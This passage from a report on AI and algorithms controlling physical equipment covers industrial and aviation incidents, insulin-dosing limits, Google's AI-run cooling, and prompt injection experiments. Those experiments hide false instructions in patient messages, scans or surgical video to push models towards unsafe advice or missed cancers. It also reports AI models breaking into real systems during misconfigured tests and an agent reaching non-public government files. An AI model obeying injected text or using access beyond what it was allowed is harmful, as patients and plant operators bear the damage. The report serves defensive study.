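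In Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, false readings from one sensor led MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly until it crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020).

The wrong readings in the Indonesian crash came from a genuine, correctly connected sensor. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, as World of Aviation reported from the Indonesian investigation. A warning that the two sensors disagreed could have revealed the problem to the crew and mechanics, but Boeing had not enabled it correctly. In the glucose attack by Bird and colleagues, the controller also responded correctly to a false value from a trusted sensor.

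Boeing relied on the pilots to notice and counter a malfunction. Krisher (2020) reported the committee's finding that a company test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to recognise and respond to MCAS, a delay the pilot considered "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed a four-second response. In Ethiopia, MCAS activated four times, and according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the crew eventually could not overcome it with either the control columns or the electric trim. These crews had too little time to act and too little authority to override the automation, and a human fallback needs both.

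The enlarged function also escaped full review. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at first reserved review of the MCAS safety documents for its own staff, then delegated it to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) cites an international panel's view that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower other flight controls. A change in a component's authority therefore needs a new safety review even when its name and purpose stay the same, for example when a plant lets an AI that used to recommend set points start writing them.

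Nothing on board limited the harm in either crash. Authorities grounded the aircraft after the second one, and Boeing redesigned the function. Boeing stated that MCAS would turn on only if both sensors agreed, activate only once in response to an erroneous reading, and stay within a limit that pilots could override with the control column. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, as the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues implies. Detecting a disagreement is enough for MCAS, because pilots can fly the aircraft with it switched off, but it would not be enough for a function the aircraft could not fly without.

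### Outsiders with an insider's power

In early 2000, the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, began to malfunction. Pumps stopped, alarms failed to reach the central computer and stations lost contact. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, reconstruct the events from court records. Vitek Boden had supervised the installation of the system's radio-controlled equipment for a contractor. He resigned in December 1999, and the council turned him down for a job. At least 46 times, he drove around the area sending commands to the pumps by radio, and 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

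Boden could still command the pumps after he left his job and lost the authority to do so. The network identified each of the 142 pumping stations only by its number, so anyone with the contractor's equipment and software could pose as a station. The council could not shut him out by cancelling an account or changing a key, because there were none. An investigator renumbered one station so that he could recognise false messages carrying its old number, but the intruder then switched to another number.

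The alarms travelled over the same radio network as the commands, so the weakness that put the pumps at risk also affected the alarms. On his last evening, Boden disabled the alarms at four stations, leaving the operators without warning. Technicians limited the damage by travelling to the stations to correct faults, and the attacks ended when police arrested him.

Staff at first blamed installation errors, which seemed more likely in a new system. They began to suspect a person when the settings kept changing even after they had reinstalled all the software. Abrams and Weiss describe a council with no cyber security policies or defences, so the case is weak evidence of how a better protected system would fare. But it shows how much an intruder can do with detailed knowledge of a system. This intruder probably knew the system better than the council's own technical staff did.

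In December 2015, intruders took over operators' workstations at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. A US government team interviewed the companies' staff, who believed the intruders had obtained genuine login details beforehand. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) lists the blackout among attacks attributed to Russia.

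The intruders used the operators' own control screens, so the equipment received the same commands that operators normally send. A reference monitor of the kind Anderson proposed would have allowed these commands, because its list permits an operator to open a breaker. A gate could still limit how many breakers one workstation may open within a few minutes without a second person's approval. Engineers would have to allow for emergencies in which operators must disconnect many customers quickly to save the rest of the grid. Staff restored power within hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, which the intruders could not prevent from the control screens.

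An AI agent that used an operator's account would raise the same difficulty, because the equipment could not distinguish its commands from the operator's.

### An intruder inside the safety system

In the Triton intrusion of 2017, attackers reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI, they moved from the plant's office network to its control network and from there to the safety controllers. Their malware gave them complete remote control of those controllers.

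The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) summarises an indictment over the intrusion. It alleges that the attackers designed Triton so that the plant could run unsafely while appearing to operate normally. A jammed shut-off valve would fail a test, but a compromised controller might report no fault until the plant needed it to act. No court has tested the allegations.

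Each safety controller had a key switch that, in its normal position, blocked new code, so nobody could reprogram the controller without first turning the key at the cabinet. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, some controllers at the plant were protected in this way, but others were running with the key in the programming position. Somebody had forgotten to turn the key back on those controllers, so the switch no longer protected them from remote attackers.

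Faults in the malware caused an anomaly that the controllers detected, and the plant shut itself down, which limited the harm. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the controllers began a safe shutdown after a check on the code in their redundant processors. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2017), Mandiant, the security company that investigated, judged with moderate confidence that the attackers were developing a way to physically damage the plant and had shut it down by accident.

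Good design contributed to the outcome, because the controllers moved to a safe state when their own checks failed. The attackers' mistake also contributed, since better-written malware might have passed those checks and left the plant without its last automatic protection. The first shutdown, in June, did not end the intrusion, and a second followed in August. Afterwards the attackers returned to a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

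The intruders reached both the ordinary controls and the safety system through connected networks, so the controllers' safety integrity level was a poor measure of the risk. The FBI recommends isolating the networks used by safety systems, using one-way links for any data those systems send out, and showing an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a key is in the programming position. These measures don't depend on recognising the malware, so they would also work against a version without the bugs.

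### From a wind farm to a heating plant

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes the attacks as purely destructive in purpose and compares them to arson.

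The attackers disabled communication equipment at the substations, so the grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity because generation did not depend on that equipment. In two cases the attackers also disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults. CERT Polska warns that the intruders' access created a risk of disruption to generation, although its analysis found that even the loss of all 30 sites would not have destabilised the national grid.

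The weaknesses were ordinary. Every affected site had an internet-facing remote-access device that lacked multi-factor authentication, and much of the equipment behind it still used default passwords. Some of the controllers could verify the digital signature on new software, which might have stopped the attackers from installing their corrupted version, but nobody had turned that feature on. The feature also had a flaw that allowed it to be bypassed.

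According to the report, the attackers wiped operator-screen computers that still used a default administrator password they knew. Where a site had changed the password on the same kind of computer, they tried to get in, failed and left it undamaged. Intruders had been active at the large heating plant months earlier, and in December they tried to wipe its computers. Security software detected changes to decoy files that no legitimate program would need to modify, and it stopped the destruction on more than 100 machines.

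CERT Polska later discovered that a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, had also been attacked that morning. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) traces the intrusion to one of the wind farms. The farm and the heating plant had no dealings with each other, but each had a device on the same private cellular network, which a grid operator used to communicate with its sites. Owners commonly trusted such networks because outsiders could not join them. But this one let any device contact any other, and the heating plant's device still had its default password. That device was also connected to the controllers of the steam turbine and the water treatment system.

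The grid operator had set strict rules for the channel that carried its commands to the wind farm, and the farm followed them. The attackers got in through the administration page of the router that provided the channel, which no rule covered. An AI gate can have the same gap in its management access if it checks every set point but anyone on the office network can log in and edit its rules.

The attackers stopped the turbine and the water treatment, and locked the controllers with a password. Staff began restoring the controllers while the intruders were still in the network. Resetting them and reloading saved copies of the control programs kept the outage short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The resets also deleted the controllers' logs, which might have shown investigators what the attackers had done. A plant can restore its controllers quickly without losing this evidence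 if it continuously copies its logs to a separate machine.

CERT Polska now advises companies to treat a private network they cannot inspect as if it were the internet. In Biba's terms, messages from that network should carry a low integrity level until they have been checked. The agency found this configuration was common in Poland when it surveyed companies, and believes it is also widely used in other countries.

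Published sources agree less about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure largely overlapped with that of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* (2026) reported that the original attacks were formally attributed in July to Russia's Federal Security Service, while CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, blames Electrum, which Lee also holds responsible for the Ukrainian blackout. A plant needs much the same defences whichever group was responsible.

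AI is lowering the skill needed for attacks like these. CERT Polska judged that a language model had probably written part of a file-destroying program used that day against a Polish manufacturer. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes tests by the security company Frenos in which three of ten models produced successful plans for attacking industrial systems in roughly 90% of attempts. The models only had to plan the attacks, not carry them out.

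### The cases compared

| Case | Who or what held authority | Boundary that failed | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–1987 | Software that positioned the turntable and turned on the beam | Nothing independent checked the software's commands | Hardware protection, added in 1987 |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | MCAS, acting on one sensor | MCAS did not compare its reading with the second sensor's | Grounding of the aircraft after the second crash |
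| Maroochy, 2000 | Anyone with the contractor's radio equipment and software | The network accepted a station number as proof of identity | Technicians on site, then an arrest |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Anyone in control of an operator's workstation | Outsiders could reach the workstations with staff logins | Staff who closed the breakers by hand |
| Triton, 2017 | Anyone able to load code into the safety controllers | The control network led to the safety system, and some keys were in the programming position | Automatic shutdown, set off by faults in the malware |
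| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Anyone with an administrator's login | Remote access needed no second proof of identity | Generation that did not depend on the damaged equipment |
| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | A device with access to the plant's controllers | The plant trusted a network that it shared with strangers | Operators who quickly reloaded saved programs |

In most of these cases, the equipment carried out commands of a kind it was built to accept. The damage was usually contained by something the faulty component or the intruder could not reach, such as a hardware circuit, a manually operated breaker or a saved copy of a program. Triton is a partial exception, because the attackers had reached the controllers that shut the plant down.

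People had also wrongly assumed that several of the boundaries were in place. The owners of the Polish heating plant believed that outsiders could not access the cellular network, and a key switch protects a controller only while someone keeps it in the right position.

AI developers made a similar mistake in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the tests as isolated simulations, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Telling a model about a boundary does not enforce it, so a test that must stay isolated needs a network with no route out, which holds regardless of what the model believes or decides.

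### What case reports can establish

A standard example of an attack on a water supply may not have been an attack. In February 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that an intruder had taken remote control of a computer at the city's water plant and raised the set point for sodium hydroxide, a caustic treatment chemical, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator noticed the change and reversed it at once. In 2023, the former city manager called the incident a non-event and suggested that an employee had probably made a mistake. The FBI said it had investigated but could not confirm a targeted intrusion.

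The control screen at the Oldsmar water plant accepted a set point 111 times the normal value. A range check would have stopped the change whether a stranger or an employee entered it. The public evidence does not settle whether Oldsmar should be counted as an attack.

Investigations are good at showing that a particular chain of events is possible on real equipment and at identifying the safeguard that interrupted it, such as the two passwords on the Polish operator screens. Even these findings can be wrong when the records are poor. AECL blamed a switch for the Hamilton overdose, but Leveson and Turner consider a software error more likely because the patient's injuries resembled those in a later accident that investigators traced to software.

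Investigations cannot show how often accidents and intrusions happen. The smaller Polish plant assumed that a contractor had made a mistake during maintenance, and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. The investigation still took more than three months and relied partly on a router whose older software had kept its event log through a factory reset. If the intrusion had happened alone, or if the router had been up to date, the shutdown might still be recorded as a contractor's mistake.

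Reporting has long been incomplete elsewhere too. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study from the 1980s that found the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) noted that no comprehensive public collection of such incidents existed. Lee, whose company Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, says that after an incident, too many operators cannot determine what happened, when or why. Lee expects AI to make this harder by adding automated decisions to systems that already keep poor records.

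Calculating a rate would require a complete list of incidents, the number of plants that had the same weakness but were never attacked, and the number of attacks that a gate or an interlock stopped and nobody investigated. Published cases overrepresent failures that were dramatic enough to prompt an inquiry.

None of the cases described here shows prompt injection causing physical harm in critical infrastructure. That is weak evidence about the risk, because the equipment in the accidents and the older intrusions had no language model to inject. In a plant that has one, investigators could recognise an injection only if they had a record of the model's inputs before it acted. Without that record, a set point that came from a contractor's hidden instruction would look like an ordinary mistake by the AI.

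## Algorithms already in control of equipment and patients

Investigators mostly study systems that failed, but systems in ordinary service can also show how much authority designers gave an algorithm and what they built to confine it. Automated insulin delivery is unusually well documented because the FDA publishes its requirements for each part and summaries of many products. Google has described how it let an AI run the cooling in some of its data centres. Much less is public about control algorithms in power, water and manufacturing.

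### The sensor, the algorithm and the pump

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. They need a steady background supply, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, to cover meals or correct a high reading. Too little insulin makes them ill over hours or days, and too much can quickly cause a dangerous drop in glucose.

An automated insulin delivery system consists of a glucose sensor, a pump and a dosing algorithm that uses the sensor's readings to control the pump directly. According to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, current algorithms commonly adjust the insulin every five minutes, based on predicted glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead. Nearly all of them still need the patient to enter the carbohydrate in each meal.

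The FDA reviews the sensor, pump and algorithm separately, which MedTech Dive describes as a way to give patients more choice. The agency created a class for sensors in 2018 and classes for pumps and algorithms in 2019. Each class has special controls, which are requirements that every product in it must meet.

FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) requires a clinical study to show with 95% confidence that more than 87% of a sensor's readings are within 20% of the true blood value. It also allows no reading above 180 mg/dL when the true value is below 70, because an algorithm acting on that reading would give insulin to someone whose glucose was already too low. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day, so one that only just passed could be wrong by more than 20% in about 37 of them. Algorithms therefore have to tolerate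 bad readings even without an attack.

The FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) covers pumps that accept commands from an outside algorithm. The pump must authenticate any device it pairs with and keep working safely if it receives data outside the specified bounds. If it loses contact with the algorithm, it must maintain safe treatment, for example by returning to a preset rate. It must record every delivery, command, confirmation, alarm, malfunction and lost connection. The FDA wanted these records partly because, without them, it may be impossible to tell which part caused a dosing error in a system built from several companies' parts.

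The algorithm has the strictest limits on what it may connect to. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) allows it to take glucose readings only from sensors in the approved class and command only pumps in the approved class, unless the FDA accepts another type. These limits correspond to one row of Anderson's access matrix. The maker must also provide a way to update the software safely, and agree with the makers of connected devices on who will investigate complaints and injuries.

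These controls are much less effective at establishing whether a reading is true. In the glucose attack by Bird and colleagues, for example, the false values came from a genuine sensor. *A narrative commentary about interoperability in medical devices and data* (Jendle, Adolfsson and colleagues, 2023) notes that automated systems' limited computing power restricts how well they can check data and deal with outliers.

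Such an error can occur without an attacker. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the Omnipod 5 algorithm warns patients who take hydroxyurea not to use the algorithm. The drug can make the sensor read too high, and the algorithm could respond with enough insulin to cause severe low blood sugar. The safeguard is a warning that the patient has to read and follow.

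### Limits on the dose

A dose limit still works when a false reading has passed every other check. Makers must state the maximum rate and maximum bolus on the label, but the special controls do not set one figure for all pumps. Makers also add their own limits to the algorithm.

The limits below come from diaTribe's *Tandem’s Control-IQ Cleared in United States*, the review *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, FDA documents on DEKA Loop and Omnipod 5, and FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for Basal-IQ.

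| System | Limit on what the algorithm may do |
|---|---|
| Control-IQ | Give one automatic correction an hour during the day, at about 60% of a full correction |
| MiniMed 780G | Give automatic corrections up to 12 times an hour, totalling at most 8% of the daily insulin dose in 45 minutes |
| DEKA Loop | Stay within a maximum basal rate and maximum bolus, which the patient sets with a clinician |
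| Omnipod 5 | Give no more than the preset basal insulin after 20 minutes without sensor data |
| Basal-IQ | Withhold insulin for at most 120 minutes in any 150 |

For a patient who uses 40 units of insulin a day, the MiniMed 780G limits automatic corrections to 3.2 units in 45 minutes. A false high reading could still cause harm, but more slowly, which gives the patient time to notice. The 45-minute limit alone does not cap the total over a whole night. The 780G also holds back a correction if it predicts that glucose would fall below 79 mg/dL within two hours, but false readings could make that prediction wrong.

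The Basal-IQ limit protects against withholding insulin for too long. The algorithm could only suspend insulin, and without the limit, a sensor stuck at a low value could have cut the patient off indefinitely. Designers therefore need to limit both how much treatment an algorithm can give and how long it can withhold it.

Omnipod 5's preset basal rate is a fallback controller, as in the Simplex design. The system switches to it automatically when sensor readings are missing, and the patient can also return to it by switching the algorithm off. Jamming the sensor's signal therefore puts the patient on an older form of treatment, while falsifying the signal leaves the algorithm in control.

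Where a limit is stored also affects what it protects against. Omnipod 5's algorithm runs partly in the pump and partly in an app, which may be on the patient's own phone. Medtronic's SmartGuard algorithm is part of the pump's built-in software, according to a device description reproduced by Innolitics. A limit in the same program as the algorithm can contain the effects of a bad reading, but it offers little protection against a tampered update, which could change both.

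Tight limits on an insulin algorithm can shift dosing decisions to a patient who may be unwell and half asleep. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* explains that algorithms may struggle during illness or after a fatty meal, when a patient needs more insulin than the preset amounts allow. Patients then give themselves extra doses by hand and sometimes overcorrect.

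The benefits are considerable in ordinary use. The main Omnipod 5 trial followed 240 people for 13 weeks. The share of time spent in the target range, 70 to 180 mg/dL, rose from 52.5% to 68.0% for children and from 64.7% to 73.9% for older patients. Three people had severe low blood sugar, which the FDA's summary does not attribute to the automation. One participant developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after a suspected failure at the site where the insulin entered the body. The trial compared patients' results with those from their own earlier treatment and had no separate control group.

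### The 2019 recall and the patients who built their own

In June 2019, Medtronic recalled two older insulin pump lines, the MiniMed 508 and the MiniMed Paradigm. Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notification* told users that someone nearby with the right skills and equipment could connect to the pump by radio, change its settings and control insulin delivery. Medtronic could not update these pumps. FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) advised patients to switch to a better protected model, which Medtronic would provide. About 4,000 US patients may have been affected, according to ACP's *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019).

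Some patients valued the weakness in these pumps because it let them connect their own open-source dosing software. Newer pumps typically block unapproved devices, and *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* reports that in many countries only a few compatible models remain, many of them out of warranty. A patient who accepted a secure replacement could therefore lose a working treatment.

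It is less clear how well these systems worked. In *Open source automated insulin delivery*, Oliver, Reddy and colleagues (2019) found reports of better glucose control and sleep, but mostly from small groups of keen early users. There was no system for recording injuries, but they had no doubt that some users had had severe low blood sugar. They recommended replacing the old pumps with modern equipment and validated connections. Two of the five researchers worked for Roche Diabetes Care and Dexcom, which sell diabetes devices.

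Later evidence is more favourable. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”*, discuss a randomised trial of AndroidAPS, one of the open-source systems. Its results were similar to those of commercial systems, and it raised no safety concerns. Twenty people took part for four weeks, too few to reveal a rare overdose. *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* notes that a patient outside the trial had already received too much insulin by accident, which led the FDA to warn against unauthorised systems.

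### The dispute over who controls a patient's device

Patients who build their own systems argue that they live with the disease constantly and should decide how a device attached to their body treats it. *Towards better Diabetes Data Rights* traces the movement partly to frustration with companies that restricted patients' access to their own data and control over their own devices. Some of the disagreement is about specific settings. For example, the lowest glucose target Omnipod 5 allows is 110 mg/dL, and some patients want to aim lower.

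Manufacturers and regulators respond that somebody has to test the combination of sensor, algorithm and pump, and take responsibility when it fails. Jendle and colleagues point out that responsibility is already unclear when companies combine approved parts. It is even less clear when a parent assembles the system for a child. Dickson, Bell and colleagues (2021), in *#WeAreNotWaiting DIY artificial pancreas systems and challenges for the law*, found that nobody could say with confidence who would be liable.

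According to Oliver and colleagues' summary of a 2018 legal review for the German Diabetes Association, patients in Germany may assemble a system for themselves but can be prosecuted for building one and giving it to another patient. The device makers are not liable for this unintended use of their products. Clinicians must explain the dangers and should not encourage patients to use such a system.

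Security is a weaker argument against patient control than it appears. The old pumps accepted their owner's software only because they accepted anyone's. A pump could instead authenticate its owner and then obey whichever algorithm the owner had chosen, within a maximum dose that the pump enforces. This would keep out strangers with a radio, but it would not show that the algorithm is any good, and a patient could still be tricked into pairing the pump with a malicious copy. Cryptography therefore cannot settle the main question, which is how much untested software a competent adult may use on themselves.

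The FDA's separate classes are a partial compromise because they let patients mix approved parts. Tidepool, a diabetes technology organisation, says its Tidepool Loop is the first community-led system the FDA has cleared. It lets patients set a glucose target as low as 87 mg/dL. But the regulator still limits patients' choices, because an approved algorithm may command only approved pumps. Oliver and colleagues thought the US model did not fully resolve the issue of patient-built systems. As of 2023, the EU had no comparable route for approving interchangeable parts.

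### Google's data-centre cooling

A data centre uses pumps, chillers and cooling towers to remove the heat its servers produce. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported on a system that recommended settings for this equipment. They had trained neural networks on past sensor data to predict how efficiently a data centre would use energy. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could discard recommendations likely to break operating limits. In a live trial, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%.

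Operators still had to carry out the recommendations, and they found that this took too much effort and supervision. By August 2018, Google had let the AI control the cooling directly at several data centres. Inconvenience is an ordinary reason to give an algorithm authority, and it can apply at any plant where good advice arrives faster than staff can act on it.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, which the two companies published that month, describes a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

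1. The cloud-based AI collects readings from thousands of sensors at the site.
2. It predicts how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and drops any action in which it has low confidence.
3. It picks the actions that should save the most energy, and software in the cloud checks them against safety limits that the operators have defined.
4. The chosen actions travel to the data centre, where the local control system checks them again, against its own limits, before carrying them out.

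Operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the site to the conventional rules that ran it before. The site also returns to those rules automatically if the AI control system fails or loses contact. The local check matters most for security because an intruder who took over the cloud service could send any action, but the site would still reject those outside its limits, provided the intruder could not also edit the limits. The two checks are less independent against false readings, since a faulty or falsified temperature reading may cause both to fail.

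Google also gave the AI a narrower operating range than it could have, accepting smaller savings for greater reliability. Savings began at about 12% and rose to about 30% after around nine months as the AI gathered more data. These are Google's own figures, and they depend on how well the earlier conventional rules performed. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, applied a related DeepMind system to two commercial buildings and saved about 9% and 13%.

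This arrangement suits cooling because temperatures in a large building change over minutes, which gives the local system time to refuse an action and the conventional rules time to take over. A five-minute cycle that runs through the cloud would be too slow for a car's brakes. Google's account omits some details that an engineer elsewhere would want, such as how often the local check rejected an action and how often operators took back control.

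### AI in utilities and industry

On 17 September 2026, the New York State Public Service Commission ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations. Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026) quotes the main requirements. Each utility had to file a description of every AI system, including its purpose and level of human oversight. A second filing had to explain how the utility tests AI before use, verifies it and lets people override it. Both were due by 16 November, unless the Commission's secretary granted more time.

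Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the Commission was acting on what it called a "growing dependency" on AI. The regulator had to order such a list, which suggests that little was public beforehand. Arizona is at an earlier stage. A commissioner there opened an inquiry in March 2026 into how utilities use AI in areas including storm response, plant operations and distribution, and the state scheduled a workshop with utilities for October.

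Most known uses of AI by utilities do not involve controlling equipment. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, mentions facility inspections, power outage models and customer service. An AI that predicts where a storm will bring down lines cannot open a breaker, but it can still do harm, for example by sending repair crews to the wrong town.

New York's inventory should show whether any utility has gone further, although that depends on how fully the utilities answer. A company could truthfully report that a model "optimises pump schedules" with an operator "in the loop", but the regulator would also need to know which equipment the model's account can write to, where the limits on its commands are stored, and whether the operator approves each change or only watches a screen. At the mixing tank, the AI's stated purpose was to adjust two set points, but its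 account could also open the valve.

An inventory can also go out of date quickly, because vendors update models and staff connect them to new tools. Ampyx Cyber, a security consultancy, illustrates this with an OpenAI agent that gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website in June 2026. OpenAI says it did not learn of the access for about eight weeks. A utility usually knows less about what a vendor's agent is doing than the vendor does. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) says that utilities will report twice a year, but the order itself requires only the two filings due in November.

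Industry surveys are less informative about AI's control of equipment than their headline figures suggest. Rockwell Automation, which sells industrial controllers, reported in 2025 that 95% of the manufacturers it surveyed had invested in AI or planned to within five years. That figure includes companies that only had plans, and it counts a chatbot for office staff the same as a model that moves valves. Rockwell also benefits if the market looks large. A more useful survey would record which of the five degrees of authority each system has.

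Some industrial AI controls valves directly. In 2022, the control company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR reported that an AI had run a distillation process at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. Existing automatic methods could not control that process, so experienced staff had been adjusting the valves by hand. The trial shows that direct AI control of a chemical process is possible, but it covered only one unit at one plant, so it is little evidence of how common such control is.

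Language models have been used for control more recently. One published example is the spray-coating interface by Hofmann and others. Taukoor and colleagues note that it has no safety check between the model and the controller.

The spray-coating design lacks safeguards that the older systems have. An insulin pump must authenticate the algorithm and handle out-of-range data safely, and Google's local controller checks each action against limits that the operators set. In the spray-coating design, a misunderstood request or an injected instruction goes directly to the controller, so the only protection is whatever limits and interlocks the machine's engineers have programmed into it. These may be good, but engineers typically write such limits for a trained operator, who would not normally enter a strange value just because a document suggested it.

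Hofmann's interface shows that connecting a language model to machines is simple enough for a small team to do before anyone has designed the gate. It is one published design, so it does not establish that factories commonly connect them this way.

### What years of safe operation can show

Records from working systems are good evidence about ordinary faults. They can show how often a sensor drops out, whether the fallback takes over smoothly and whether patients are healthier. Even for these questions, the records need to cover many people. The FDA's summary of the Omnipod 5 trial, which had 240 participants, attributes no cases of severe low blood sugar to the automation. When no cases are observed, a standard statistical rule puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate at about 3 divided by the number of people, so the trial can rule out only rates above roughly 1 in 80 over 13 weeks.

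For attacks, the same calculation does not work. The expected number of successful attacks is

number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds.

If nobody has tried to attack the system, the result is zero however weak the system is. The chance of success may also change suddenly when someone publishes a method of attack.

An FDA official quoted by 24x7 knew of no patients harmed by the weakness in the recalled MiniMed pumps, but considered the risk significant if nobody addressed it. Patients who built their own systems had used the open radio link every day for years, which showed that outside equipment could command a pump. A pump with a secure link would also have had no reported attacks, so a buyer could not have used that record to tell which of the two pumps would resist one.

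## Experiments that attack medical AI, robots and home assistants

Researchers test how well AI systems resist attacks by attacking them, using test accounts, stored medical images and simulated patients. Since 2025 they have published prompt injection experiments on AI that advises patients, reads scans, watches surgery, plans a robot's movements or runs devices in a home. The attacks' success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the experiment.

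### Medical advice, scans and surgery

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a chatbot. They wrote 12 scenarios, such as a severe cough or nausea in pregnancy, and ran each on three small commercial models. In half the conversations, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's message on its way to the model. They counted an attack as successful if the model then recommended an unsafe treatment.

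That happened in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 ordinary ones. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the bad recommendation persisted even after the patient asked about safety.

The paper reports that 33 of 36 attacks (91.7%) succeeded in extremely high-harm scenarios, such as recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. But it lists five scenarios at this level, which makes 45 attacks, so this figure was probably swapped with the one for high-harm scenarios, 42 of 45 (93.3%). The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

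In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried a refined attack on larger models, using only the thalidomide scenario. It succeeded in all five runs on each of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With so few runs, even five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%.

These attacks also assume that the attacker can change the patient's messages, for example through a malicious browser extension. Someone with that access could probably change the chatbot's answer on the patient's screen too, and no improvement in the model would prevent that. The hidden instructions arrive as part of the user's own message, which the model is supposed to follow, so training a model to distrust outside documents may do little against these attacks. Such training could still help with the contractor's note at the mixing tank.

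Vision-language models take in images as well as text, so an attacker can feed them false text through a scan. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four such models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including CT scans, endoscopy and tissue slides. The 594 attacks were meant to make the models overlook the cancer, and some used text that a person would not easily notice in the image. GPT-4o missed 22% of the lesions without an attack and 89% with one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate rose from 17% to 57%.

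The researchers also had a second copy of each model look for malicious content and correct the first copy's answer. Neither this nor an instruction to behave ethically worked for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Reka Core, but the instruction cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. A second copy is a weak safeguard because it processes the same image and has the same flaws as the first.

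In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) showed four models 100 short clips of surgery and colonoscopy and asked questions such as whether a clip showed bleeding or whether a sponge was still inside the patient's abdomen. They then added false text to either the question or the video.

| Correct answers (%) | No attack | False text in the question | False text throughout the video |
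|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 45 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74 | 26 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70 | 21 | 16 |
| o4-mini-high | 65 | 21 | 24 |

Random guessing would score about 40% on this mix of questions. Three of the models scored well below that, so the false text steered them towards particular wrong answers as well as making their answers more random. It could mislead in either direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 100% to 77% on clips with bleeding when the text denied it, and from 90% to 67% on clips without bleeding when the text reported some.

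Surgical staff might not notice such an attack on their screen if the false text looks like an ordinary equipment readout. With text like this, o4-mini-high detected bleeding in only 50% of the clips that showed bleeding, the same as with conspicuous text. False text in a single frame also lowered every model's overall accuracy.

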